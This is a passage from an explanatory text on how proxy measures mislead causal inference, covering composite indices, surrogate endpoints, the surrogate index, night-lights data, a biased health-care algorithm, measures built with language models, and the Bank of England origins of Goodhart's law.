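The error is also partly systematic. GDP rises when families replace their own care with paid care, so it tends to overstate living standards in countries where more women have jobs. Suppose a researcher asks whether women's employment affects children's health, and let w now be the share of women in paid work. Assume that health y depends only on living standards x*, so y = x*, and that GDP per head x has no random error but counts some extra paid care, so x = x* + 0.2w. Then y = x − 0.2w. The regression gives women's employment a coefficient of −0.2, as if it harmed children, only because of how GDP counts care.

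Bellemare recommends careful wording. In a study of female genital cutting, he and his co-authors wrote of women who "report having undergone" it because nobody had checked whether they had. Similarly, researchers who control for GDP per head should say so rather than say they controlled for living standards. This wording tells readers what the researchers did, but it doesn't correct the error in the coefficient on women's employment.

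### Composite indices and the near-impossibility theorem

The same difficulties arise with any composite index used in a regression. Millimet and Paloyo analyze them for the general case, in which a researcher combines several indicators z₁, z₂, … into an index x = λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂ + … and must choose the weights λ.

Many economists set the index's weights by principal component analysis (PCA), which makes the index vary as much as possible between cases, regardless of why the indicators vary. Suppose two indicators both measure x*, which has variance 1, with random errors of variance 0.5 and 4. PCA gives them weights of 0.26 and 0.97, so the noisier indicator dominates the index. The weights that best predict x* are 0.62 and 0.08. Most researchers first put the indicators on a common scale, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

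Whatever the weights, a regression on the index and another variable w gives w a coefficient that approaches

γ + βδ* − bδ

as the sample grows. Here γ is the true effect of w, and b is the coefficient on the index. The slopes δ* and δ come from regressing the construct and the index on w. In the democracy example this is 0 + 1 × 0.5 − 0.43 × 0.5, which gives the same 0.29 as before. The false part vanishes only if the two products happen to be equal.

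That is why Millimet and Paloyo call the choice of an index an identification choice. Economists use *identification* to refer to the assumptions that let them estimate a particular effect from data, such as the assumption that a treatment was assigned at random. Using an index adds another assumption, that the index omits nothing about the construct that the other variables could pick up. Researchers routinely defend assumptions about random assignment at length but treat the one about the index as data preparation.

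Their near-impossibility theorem shows that no linear index, whatever its weights, can guarantee correct estimates of both β and γ, however large the sample. The theorem assumes that the true relation is linear, that the regression would give the right answers if x* were observable, and that the construct affects the outcome. It also assumes that the indicators do not fully determine w and that they are either formative or reflective with independent random errors.

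The democracy example shows how this comes about. If the researcher multiplies her proxy by 0.43, its coefficient rises from 0.43 to 1, which is the true effect. But rescaling a proxy does not add information to it, so the democracy score keeps its 0.29. With several indicators, the weights that give the right β are those in the best prediction of the construct from the indicators and w together:

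x* = λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂ + … + ζw + ν

The index contains every term on the right-hand side except ζw and the unpredictable remainder ν. Omitting ζw adds βζ to the coefficient on w. Nobody can calculate these weights without observing x*.

The word "near" allows for two exceptions. Both estimates can be right if w adds no information about the construct beyond what the indicators provide (ζ = 0), which is plausible mainly when w is a randomly assigned treatment. They can also be right if the errors in the index offset the problem exactly, which Millimet and Paloyo consider generally incompatible with how linear indices are built. The theorem does not apply when the index is the thing of interest. For example, if a law grants aid to households below a certain poverty score, a study of that score is not using it as a stand-in for a hidden construct.

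In their simulations, they tested how often a variable with no effect would appear to have one. In the worst scenarios, the false-positive rate reached about 75% for PCA and 81% for a simple average of standardised indicators, the two indices they regard as most popular in economics. In the best scenarios, it was close to the correct 5%. Adding increasingly noisy indicators did not help, and it made simple averages worse.

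### A replication and an election

Millimet and Paloyo used different indices to reanalyze a 2015 study by Pietro Ortoleva and Erik Snowberg. The study had found that overconfident people tend to be more conservative and more extreme in their politics, and its main conclusions held. Among about 2,900 respondents, a one-standard-deviation increase in overconfidence was associated with a shift of about 0.2 towards conservatism under each index.

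The results for news consumption were less stable. A one-standard-deviation increase was associated with a conservative shift of 0.06 using PCA weights and 0.19 using partial least squares, which sets the weights to fit the outcome. The larger figure is somewhat suspect because, in simulations where the construct had no effect, partial least squares found one more than a quarter of the time. Entering the four news sources separately was more informative, because the index had averaged their different associations into one small positive number. Radio listeners were more conservative, newspaper and blog readers were less conservative, and television made no clear difference.

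Their own study asked whether poor health in a community predicts how its vote changed between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. It covers 429 congressional districts, where the Republican share of the two-party vote rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points. They applied six methods to seven different sets of indicators drawn from a pool of 20, controlling each time for education and income. Any of the 42 resulting models could have appeared in a journal "without raising suspicion". The table gives the results for one method, the simple average of standardised indicators.

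| Indicators in the index of poor health | Change in Republican share per standard deviation of the index (points) | Coefficient on log median income |
|---|---|---|
| 12 conditions that shape health, such as lack of insurance and smoking | +2.0 | +6.7 |
| 8 health outcomes, such as high blood pressure and premature deaths | −1.2 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| All 20 | +0.5 (not significant) | +3.4 (not significant) |

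A reader of the first row would conclude that Republicans gained most where health was poor, and a reader of the second would conclude the opposite. The apparent role of income changes as well, although the income data are the same in every row. (Under PCA, one set of four outcomes has exactly the same published results as the set of 12 conditions, presumably a copying error, but the reversal does not depend on it.)

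Millimet and Paloyo suggest that the indices measure different things, and that worsening conditions and worsening outcomes may be related to the vote in opposite ways, but they do not claim that any row is right. The indices may instead pick up other differences between districts, such as age, since the models control only for education and income. If so, the choice of index could matter less in a study with better controls.

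### What Millimet and Paloyo recommend

They want researchers to first state how the indicators relate to the construct, because a remedy that works for reflective indicators can fail for formative ones.

If the indicators are effects of the construct, one can be used to correct for the noise in another. Suppose z₁ = x* + u₁ and z₂ = x* + u₂. Instead of using the usual slope, the researcher divides cov(z₂, y), which is β var(x*), by cov(z₂, z₁), which is var(x*). The result is β, without shrinkage. This *instrumental variable* estimate requires the two errors to be unrelated, which is doubtful if, say, the same person's mood affected both answers. When var(x*) is 1 and the errors have a covariance of 0.25, the method gives β/1.25, or 80% of the true effect. The method fails altogether for formative indicators, because z₂ is then part of the construct and affects the outcome directly.

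Researchers can also put all the indicators into the regression separately and add up their coefficients. Darren Lubotsky and Martin Wittenberg proved in 2006 that for reflective indicators this gives the same estimate as the best index whose weights sum to one. Some bias remains, but readers can see which indicators account for the result. Structural equation models estimate the measurement errors and the effects together. Westfall and Yarkoni also favour these models, but the models need at least three indicators (or additional assumptions) and depend on the errors being unrelated.

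Whatever method researchers use, Millimet and Paloyo ask them to report results from several defensible indices and to provide the raw indicators and code. They do not think such checks can replace deciding what the index is meant to measure. In the election study, estimates range from −1.3 to +2.3 points across all the indices, which is of little use to someone who has not decided what "community health" means. A researcher who cannot decide may still report the effect of the index itself, provided she does not present it as the effect of health.

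### When the cause has many versions

So far we have assumed that the construct is a single hidden quantity with a single effect β. In *Constructed measures and causal inference*, VanderWeele (2020) argues that no such quantity exists for most psychological and social constructs.

Body mass index, for example, is easy to measure. In a British study of 3.6 million people that VanderWeele discusses, among people who had never smoked, those with an index of 30 died at a rate 21% higher than those with an index of 25. A person could get from 30 to 25 through exercise, diet or surgery, and each might change the risk of death by a different amount, so "the effect of body mass index" does not refer to any one thing. VanderWeele calls these different ways of reaching the same number *versions of treatment*.

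He proves that the usual comparison nevertheless has a definite causal meaning. Let A be the measure, with A = 1 for a high score and A = 0 for a low one. Let K be the version that a person in fact has, Y the outcome, and C the characteristics that the study controls for. Y_k is the outcome a person would have under version k. Then

Σ_c {E(Y | A = 1, c) − E(Y | A = 0, c)} P(c) = Σ_k,c E(Y_k | c) P(k | A = 1, c) P(c) − Σ_k,c E(Y_k | c) P(k | A = 0, c) P(c)

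Researchers calculate the left side, which is the difference in average outcomes between high and low scorers with the same characteristics, averaged over the population. The right side describes an imaginary randomised trial. Each person in one arm receives a version drawn at random from those that similar high scorers have, and each person in the other arm receives one drawn at random from those that similar low scorers have. The estimand is the difference in average outcomes between these two mixtures of versions.

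Suppose, with invented figures, that people can score high on sociability by attending religious services or by joining clubs. Over 20 years, 8% of those who attend services develop heart disease, compared with 10% of everybody else, including club members. In one town, half of the high scorers attend services and half belong to clubs, so their risk is 9%. Of the low scorers, 10% attend services and the rest do neither, so their risk is 9.8%. A study there finds that sociability lowers the risk by 0.8 points. In a second town, the low scorers are the same but only 20% of the high scorers attend services, and the same study finds a reduction of 0.2 points. Both results are correct, but a programme that raised people's scores by enrolling them in clubs would not reduce heart disease in either town.

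The proof requires three assumptions. Among people with the same characteristics C, the version a person has must be unrelated to how that person would fare under each version (no confounding). A person who has version k must have the outcome Y_k. Among people with the same version and characteristics, the outcome must be unrelated to the score.

VanderWeele lists four limits on the result's usefulness. First, researchers rarely know all the versions, so they do not know exactly what they are comparing. Second, for the same reason, nobody could run the imaginary trial. Third, the result's meaning depends on the control variables. If a study of body mass index controls for exercise, its two arms no longer differ in exercise, and the estimate covers only the remaining ways of reaching a given weight. Fourth, it is hard to judge whether the versions are confounded without knowing what they are.

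Despite these serious limits, VanderWeele argues against giving up causal claims about such measures. He says that without such claims, authors and readers would in practice still draw vague causal conclusions, whereas under his interpretation they have to state the caveats.

He also proposes a test for whether a single hidden quantity alone affects the outcome. If it does, every indicator should be associated with the outcome in proportion to how well it reflects that quantity. The Satisfaction with Life Scale fails this test because four of its five items are associated with mortality, but there is effectively no evidence of an association for the item "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". A good fit in factor analysis, the standard check on such scales, cannot show whether a single quantity affects the outcome, because it examines only how the items correlate with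 one another.

### Social integration and heart disease

VanderWeele's main example is a study of 76,362 American nurses. In 1992, researchers gave each woman a score for social integration by adding four items, each worth 0 to 3 points: attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends, and marital status. They then recorded new cases of coronary heart disease until 2014. The quarter of women with the highest scores developed the disease at a 21% lower rate than the quarter with the lowest scores (hazard ratio 0.79).

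The researchers also examined each item separately. Women who attended religious services more than once a week had a hazard ratio of 0.82. The other three items had ratios close to 1, and the results were similar when all four were in the model together. Religious attendance alone could therefore account for nearly everything the index seemed to show about social integration.

The separate results give no support for befriending schemes or subsidies for local clubs as ways to prevent heart disease. A health department that saw only the 0.79 would have reason to support social contact of every kind, because the index gives as many points for friends or community groups as for religious services. Clubs and friends could still help with other outcomes, such as happiness. The results also don't show what it is about religious services that might help. Attendance itself covers services that differ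 in length, content, style of worship and what they demand of people.

Attendance also may not be the cause. The researchers controlled for age, education, average income in the woman's census tract, several medical conditions and depressive symptoms, among other things. Tract income is a proxy for a woman's own circumstances, so some confounding probably remains. VanderWeele's list of controls does not include smoking or exercise.

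Those two factors mattered a great deal in a larger British study. *Social participation and coronary heart disease risk in a large prospective study* (Floud, Balkwill and colleagues, 2015) followed 735,159 middle-aged women for an average of 8.6 years. After adjustment for only age and region, women who took part in at least one of eight social activities had 0.83 times the risk of coronary heart disease of women who took part in none. After adjustment for 11 more factors, including education, smoking, physical activity and self-rated health, the relative risk was 1.06, and it was also close to 1 for religious groups. Before the additional adjustment, bingo was the only activity associated with a higher risk, and its players were more likely to smoke and to be inactive. This suggests that the differences in risk between activities mainly reflected who chose them.

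The British result may not apply to the nurses, because the British women reported whether they belonged to a religious group but not how often they went. Adjusting for smoking or self-rated health could also remove part of a real effect if going to services helps people quit or stay well, although Floud and colleagues found little sign that women changed their habits after taking up an activity. Li, Stampfer and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Religious Service Attendance With Mortality Among Women*, adjusted the nurses' results for lifestyle and earlier attendance. Women who attended more than once a week still had a hazard ratio of 0.73 for death from cardiovascular disease, compared with women who never went. But HealthDay's *Religion Linked to Reduced All-Cause Mortality Risk* describes a study of 92,395 postmenopausal women in which religion was associated with lower overall mortality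 but not with less coronary heart disease. A health department that persuaded more people to attend services therefore could not count on preventing heart disease.

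## When the proxy is the outcome

A proxy can also stand in for the result that a study is trying to explain. An economist who wants to know what a policy does for living standards may estimate what it does to GDP. Let y* be the construct and y = y* + u the proxy. Then

effect on y = effect on y* + effect on u

If u is random noise that the policy doesn't affect, the last term is zero. The study then gets the right answer on average, though the noise means it needs more data. Noise in an outcome is therefore less harmful than noise in a cause or a control variable, unless researchers report the effect in standard deviations, as they often do for test scores and questionnaires. Noise makes scores vary more, so the same effect equals fewer standard deviations. At a reliability of 0.64, the standard deviation of the scores is 1.25 times what it would be without noise, so a true effect of 0.50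 standard deviations shrinks to 0.40. Gilbert's *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference* found in simulations that this shrinkage matters more than how researchers weight the items of a test.

A policy that changes u is a harder problem. Suppose a government subsidises paid care for the elderly, and 1,000 pairs of neighbours make the same swap as Anna and Beth. GDP rises by £50 million, but living standards do not rise. Randomly choosing which regions get the subsidy would not help, because the experiment would correctly estimate the effect on GDP, but living standards would be unaffected.

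### The surrogate condition

Medical researchers often face this problem because the outcome they care about, such as death, may take years to occur. They use a *surrogate*, an outcome they can observe sooner, such as the size of a tumour. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition under which this is safe. Let W be the treatment, S the surrogate, Y the outcome that matters, and X the patient's characteristics before treatment. The condition is

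W ⊥ Y | S, X

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Among patients with the same characteristics and the same value of the surrogate, those who got the treatment must do no better or worse than those who did not. This is true if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate and nothing unobserved affects both the surrogate and the outcome.

In a simple linear case, the treatment changes the surrogate by a, each unit of the surrogate changes the outcome by b, and the treatment also has a direct effect d that bypasses the surrogate:

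total effect = ab + d

The surrogate condition requires d = 0. If d is negative and larger than ab, a treatment that improves a beneficial surrogate does harm.

This may be what happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in the late 1980s. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and some drugs suppress those beats. The trial randomly gave either a drug or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drug had already been shown to suppress. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 patients on them died of it, compared with 16 on placebo. If suppressing the extra beats saved one patient in 100, the drugs must have killed almost six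 in 100 by some other mechanism, which the investigators did not know.

*Criteria for surrogate end points* named this type of result the *surrogate paradox*. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways the paradox can arise, one of which is a harmful direct effect, as in the equation.

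Another is confounding between the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose people with high blood levels of a vitamin live longer only because they eat well, and the vitamin itself is slightly harmful. A pill that raises those levels would then shorten lives. Randomising who gets the pill does not remove this confounding, because patients' vitamin levels still depend partly on their diet.

The paradox can also arise when the treatment changes the surrogate in some patients and the surrogate affects the outcome in others. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure by 10 points in 80 patients whose survival does not depend on it, and raise it by 10 points in 20 patients whose survival does. Average blood pressure falls by 6 points, but the drug reduces those 20 patients' chances of survival and does not change the chances of the other 80.

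A surrogate that predicts survival well can still fail. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* considers a cancer drug whose risk of lethal toxicity grows in proportion to its benefit. Patients with smaller tumours live longer, but shrinking tumours with this drug may not help anyone, because a dose that shrinks them more also fatally poisons more patients.

### Judging a surrogate before the next trial

Prentice's test for a surrogate is to regress the outcome on both the treatment and the surrogate, and see whether the treatment's coefficient disappears. The test requires a trial that has measured the outcome, where the surrogate is no longer needed. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) argues that it hardly matters whether a surrogate met the conditions in an old study, since the effect on the outcome is already known there. Researchers need to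 know whether relying on the surrogate in a new study will mislead them.

When many trials have measured both the surrogate and the outcome, researchers can compare the treatment effects on each across trials. Suppose the effect averages 1 unit on the surrogate and 0.5 on the outcome, each effect has a standard deviation of 1 between trials, and the two correlate at 0.8. If both follow normal distributions, a new drug with the average effect of 1 unit on the surrogate still has a 20% chance of doing harm. Its effect on the surrogate would have to be about 1.6 units to reduce that chance to 5%. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues extend measures of this kind to subgroups of patients, because a surrogate that is safe to rely on for most patients may be dangerous for some.

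These calculations assume that the new drug comes from the same population as the old ones, which may not hold if it works by a new mechanism. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) starts from a single earlier study and estimates how likely harm becomes as the relation between surrogate and outcome departs from what that study found. The researcher still has to judge how large a departure is plausible, which requires knowledge of how the drug works.

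### The surrogate index

Economists who study how policies affect people's earnings over decades also want results sooner. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several short-term outcomes into a single prediction of the long-term outcome. The method uses two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who got the treatment and their short-term outcomes. The second is observational and records the same short-term outcomes and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment.

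Suppose an experiment with smaller classes raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the records of earlier pupils, each point in maths goes with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of finishing school, and each point in reading with a 1-point higher chance. The estimated effect of smaller classes on finishing school is then

4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points

The *surrogate index* is a pupil's predicted chance of finishing school, given their scores and background. Its weights come from how well each score predicts the outcome, so researchers do not have to decide whether maths matters more than reading.

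The answer is correct under three assumptions. The first, *unconfoundedness*, is that treatment in the experiment is as good as random once the researchers adjust for background. Randomisation guarantees this. The second is the surrogate condition, which fails here if smaller classes also improve pupils' social skills in ways that help them later but do not show up in the tests. The third, *comparability*, is that people with the same short-term outcomes and background have the same long-term prospects, on average, in both datasets.

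Athey and colleagues use online advertisements to illustrate how a proxy can fail. In data from informative adverts, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait advert gets many clicks from people who do not want the product, so an index based only on clicks would predict sales that never happen. Including the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error, because those who clicked by mistake soon leave. For the same reason, Athey and colleagues favour using several tests rather than one when a school might teach to the test.

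### A job-training programme in California

Athey and colleagues tried the method on GAIN, a 1980s programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. Riverside County had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had followed them for 36 quarters. The programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those nine years. Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from the first few quarters, using 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the second dataset. The table compares the index with a simple extrapolation, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

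| Quarters of data used | Simple extrapolation (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index estimate was within 0.3 points of the true effect. Extrapolation gave nearly twice the true effect because the programme got people into work quickly and the control group later caught up. For quarterly earnings, the index estimate was $239 and the extrapolated estimate was $327, compared with a true effect of $249.

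This test is somewhat easier than it looks because the outcome, an average over all 36 quarters, includes the six that the index uses. Those six quarters contribute 11.7 × 6/36, or about 2 of the 6.4 points. The index's prediction for the other 4.4 points was still close, at about 4.1. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) sets a harder task with the same programme, predicting employment in the ninth year alone. Extrapolating from the first 32 quarters gave an estimate outside the confidence interval for the true effect. The index became more accurate as more quarters were included, and more accurate still when earnings and welfare payments were added to employment.

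Because the long-term results existed, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. With one quarter of data, the surrogate condition clearly failed, since people in the programme went on to work 5.2 points more than people in the control group with the same first quarter. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points, which could be chance. Comparability held up less well, as people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same first six quarters and background, a gap too large to put down to chance.

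The index was still accurate, and the formula for its bias suggests why. If the gap is the same for everybody in Riverside, the prediction is off by the same amount for the programme group and the control group, and the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The gap would bias the estimated effect if, for example, people who found work early kept their jobs for less time in Riverside than elsewhere.

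Dropping either assumption leaves even the sign of the effect uncertain. If Athey and colleagues drop the surrogate condition, data from the first six quarters are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. If they drop comparability instead, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. They therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in past experiments, which researchers could use to evaluate new training programmes.

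A method that has predicted well for one type of programme may not do so for another. Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find. Job Corps, a US programme for disadvantaged young people, kept them in training, which temporarily lowered their earnings. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tested the standard method on Job Corps, using earnings and employment in the second and third years to predict those in the fourth. It reports that the method substantially underestimated the programme's effects, and attributes this to unobserved differences in ability. A young man outside the programme who earns little may lack skills that employers want, whereas one inside it may earn little because he is in class, but the method predicts the same later outcomes for both.

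### Night lights and typhoon damage

Many poor countries have no reliable output figures for individual towns or districts, so economists often use satellite measurements of night-time light instead. The light and the output occur at the same time, but a study can still reach a wrong conclusion if the event it examines changes the error in the proxy.

The older satellite series, from the US Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), begins in 1992. A newer instrument, VIIRS, takes sharper images, and its annual data begin around 2013. Gibson, Jiang and Zhang, in *Are disaster impact estimates distorted by errors in popular night-time lights data?*, used both to estimate how expected typhoon damage affected economic activity in Philippine municipalities from 2012 to 2019. The estimated harm was over 50% larger with the DMSP data than with VIIRS.

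The older series' sensor can misplace light by up to 3 km and smears it over neighbouring pixels, as Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Illuminating the Global South*. Suppose a town emits 100 units of light and a nearby village 5, and the sensor assigns 5% of the town's light to the village. It records 95 for the town and 10 for the village. A storm then halves the town's light but not the village's, so the sensor records 47.5 and 7.5. The village's economy seems to have shrunk by a quarter, although nothing happened there. Gibson and colleagues suggest that blurring may spread the apparent effects of a shock over a wider area in this way.

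The older series is also *top-coded*, meaning its brightness scale stops at 63. If a city's true brightness falls from 200 to 100, the sensor records 63 both times, which hides the damage. The two faults can push an estimate in opposite directions, so only a comparison could show that the older series would give the larger figure in the Philippines.

The comparison also doesn't show that the VIIRS estimate is right about output. A storm that brings down power lines darkens a town until they are repaired, even if its farms and workshops keep working during the day. Light is also a weak guide to farming. Chiovelli and colleagues cite work on Indonesia, China and South Africa in which the older series tracked GDP poorly outside cities.

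Researchers who study slow changes, such as the effects of a new democracy or of opening to trade, need data from before 2013, so they cannot simply switch to VIIRS. Chiovelli and colleagues tried to repair the older series. To correct top-coding, they ranked the brightest pixels using a separate DMSP product that has no ceiling but covers only seven years, then gave them values from a statistical distribution that runs up to 2,000. To correct blurring, they used lit pixels next to dark ones, where much of the light is likely to be spillover, to estimate how strongly a pixel's brightness depends on the light around it. They then subtracted the predicted spillover everywhere, which raised the share of the world's pixels with no light in 2012 from 88% to 91%.

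They then joined the two series by degrading the newer one to match the older one. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2013, when both instruments were running, to predict a pixel's corrected DMSP value from its VIIRS values. This produced a single series from 1992 to 2023. To validate it, they compared it with household wealth, schooling and electrification in surveys and censuses from Africa, Indonesia and India. The corrected lights tracked these measures better than the uncorrected ones did, especially for changes over time and for small areas. The correction made little difference for large districts, because most stray light lands in the district it came from.

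Gibson and colleagues warn against harmonised series that degrade VIIRS to resemble DMSP, because doing so brings back the false similarity between neighbouring places. The new series should have less of this problem, because Chiovelli and colleagues remove much of the blur from the data before matching VIIRS to it. A closer correlation with household wealth is evidence that the series describes differences between places, but it doesn't show that the series can correctly estimate a typhoon's effect. VIIRS itself is the better choice for studying a recent disaster.

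### Health spending as a label for health need

An algorithm that learns from examples needs an outcome to predict, which computer scientists call the *label*. If the label is a proxy, the algorithm learns to predict the proxy, including whatever makes it differ from the construct.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Such algorithms are applied to roughly 200 million Americans a year. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasoning that sick people need expensive care.

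At the hospital studied, the algorithm scored 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). They went to emergency departments more often and had fewer outpatient visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to unequal access to care, which means the health system spends less on a Black patient than on an equally sick White one. Even an algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would reproduce this gap, so more data or a better model would not have removed it. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity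 would have raised Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new algorithms on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the manufacturer, they then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients with the same score fell by 84%.

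The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. A doctor has to diagnose an illness before it appears in the records, so the count probably understates the needs of people who seldom see a doctor. The health systems also assumed that the sickest patients gain the most from extra care, and switching the label from spending to illness does not test that assumption. But illness is closer than spending to what they wanted to know, and they already had the data.

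### Searching for a measure that gives the right answer

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare a few labels because the hospital had recorded them. With current AI, a researcher can create new measures with very little effort. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) uses the example of economic policy uncertainty, which economists measure by counting newspaper articles that express it. One researcher might search for keywords, another might ask a language model about each article, and a third might count only articles on federal policy. All three methods are defensible, and they may give different results. Changing the model or the wording of its instructions produces another measure.

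Dell and Rambachan warn that researchers can try these measures, deliberately or not, until one gives the result they want. Economists had a similar problem in the 1990s, when cheap computing let them run thousands of regressions and report the one they liked. Searching over measures is harder for a reader to notice because it happens before the regression. Dell and Rambachan cite a study in which Baumann and colleagues repeated annotation tasks from 21 published papers and found that rewording the instructions a few times could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant. They also review work in which changing the model or the instructions reversed the sign of an estimate.

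Checking that several models agree is weak protection against mistakes. The models learned from much of the same text and went through similar training, so they tend to make the same ones.

Dell and Rambachan's preferred safeguard is to label a random sample by hand. Suppose a model marks 30% of a million articles as expressing policy uncertainty. Trained readers apply a written definition to 1,000 articles chosen at random and mark 22% of them, while the model marks 30% of the same articles. The researcher then subtracts 8 points from the model's figure for the whole collection. The same method works for regression coefficients. It works however the model is biased, though a worse model leaves more uncertainty. This corrects the model's departures from the definition, but the researcher cannot tell from the hand labels whether the definition itself captures policy uncertainty.

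### Reporting a range of results

For that problem, Dell and Rambachan's *Construct Validity* (2026) outlines a method based on Cronbach and Meehl's network of predictions. The researcher lists the candidate measures and states in advance how a good measure should behave. It should correlate at least so strongly with related things, at most so strongly with things that are distinct from it, and differ by at least so much between groups that ought to differ. She keeps the measures that meet all these restrictions, estimates the effect with each, and reports the range:

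[smallest β(m), largest β(m)], over all admissible measures m

Here β(m) is the estimate with measure m, on a scale that makes the measures comparable, such as the effect of one standard deviation.

In an example with invented figures, a researcher studying how uncertainty affects business investment applies the same criteria to each of the three measures of policy uncertainty. The measure must have a correlation of at least 0.4 with share-price volatility, because investors should react to uncertain policy. Its correlation with unemployment must be between -0.3 and 0.3, because uncertainty is not the same thing as a bad economy. It should also be at least 0.5 standard deviations higher in the months around close elections than at other times.

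| Measure | Correlation with volatility | Correlation with unemployment | Rise around close elections | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.7 | −1.2% |
| Language model | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.8 | −2.5% |
| Federal policy only | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.9 | −0.4% |

The language model's measure fails the test on unemployment. It apparently picks up bad economic news in general, which would also explain why it has the strongest association with investment. The other two measures pass, so the researcher reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty goes with a fall in investment of between 0.4% and 1.2%, rather than the more striking 2.5% from the language model.

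The range depends on the thresholds. If she allowed a correlation of 0.5 with unemployment, all three measures would pass and the range would run from −2.5% to −0.4%. If she required a correlation of 0.5 with volatility, only the keyword measure would pass, and the range would shrink to a single figure, −1.2%. The result would look more precise, although she would have learned nothing new about investment. A researcher could therefore search over thresholds as easily as over measures. Dell and Rambachan want the thresholds to come from earlier evidence, benchmarks or experts, and ask researchers to publish the margin by which each measure passes or fails, so that readers can try other thresholds.

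Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The federal measure passes the volatility test by only 0.05 and might fail it in another sample, so a proper confidence interval must account for uncertainty about both the estimates and which measures belong in the range. The restrictions also need good data, and Dell and Rambachan prefer a few well-measured restrictions to many doubtful ones. Finally, the range includes only measures that someone thought of, so if all three candidates miss the same aspect of policy uncertainty, the truth may lie outside the range.

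Millimet and Paloyo advise reporting several defensible indices, and the restrictions add a public rule for which indices count as defensible. Dell and Rambachan present the method as one possible approach to a largely open question.

They add that a measure may pass such tests and still stop working once decisions depend on it. If a government postponed new regulations whenever the newspaper measure of uncertainty rose, firms that disliked the regulations would have a reason to tell journalists how uncertain they felt.

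## Why a relation breaks when it is used for control

In the studies described so far, the proxy misled researchers because it differed from the construct, even though nobody was trying to raise it. Once people's pay or careers depend on the proxy, they can make that difference larger. If we again write the proxy as the construct plus an error u, someone who needs a higher proxy can raise either term, and will often raise whichever is easier.

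When a measure is used for control, people can raise it by sacrificing things it leaves out. Suppose an insurer pays patients for walking 8,000 steps a day. The step count leaves out sleep. In a survey of people with no reason to chase steps, this makes the count a less accurate guide to health, because some people who walk little sleep well. Once the insurer starts paying, a patient who is 2,000 steps short at midnight can give up sleep to pace the kitchen until she reaches the target. A minister whose job depends on GDP growth can likewise raise GDP by subsidising families to buy the care they used to give one another unpaid. A strong correlation in old data is little protection, because it shows only that the gap between the measure and its target used to be small, not how easily someone could widen it.

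### The Bank of England's money equation

Goodhart's law comes from an attempt to control the amount of money in the British economy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when economists disagreed about whether the amount of money people want to hold is predictable. Monetarists, led by Milton Friedman, thought it was. The Bank asked Goodhart to find out, as he recalls in a memoir (Goodhart, 1997, *Whither Now?*). In 1970 he and Andrew Crockett reported a fairly stable relation for both narrow money (M1), which is roughly cash and current accounts, and broad money (£M3), which also includes deposits that pay interest.

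The Bank's equations had roughly this form:

log M* = a + b log Y + log P − c log(1 + r)

M* is the money people want to hold, Y is real income, P is the price level, and r is the interest rate on other assets, such as bonds. When r rises, people move money out of the bank and into those assets. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank research paper, Hacche estimated that b was about 0.45 for broad money up to 1971. If real income grows by 2% and prices by 6%, people will eventually want 0.45 × 2 + 6 = 6.9% more money. A central bank that wants money to grow by only 5% can raise interest rates until people want about 2% less than that.

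The Bank used this result to argue for a reform. For decades it had held down bank lending with direct limits, which were inefficient and which borrowers increasingly avoided. If the equation was stable, interest rates could restrain lending instead. In September 1971 the authorities abolished the limits, and the big banks ended their agreement on deposit rates.

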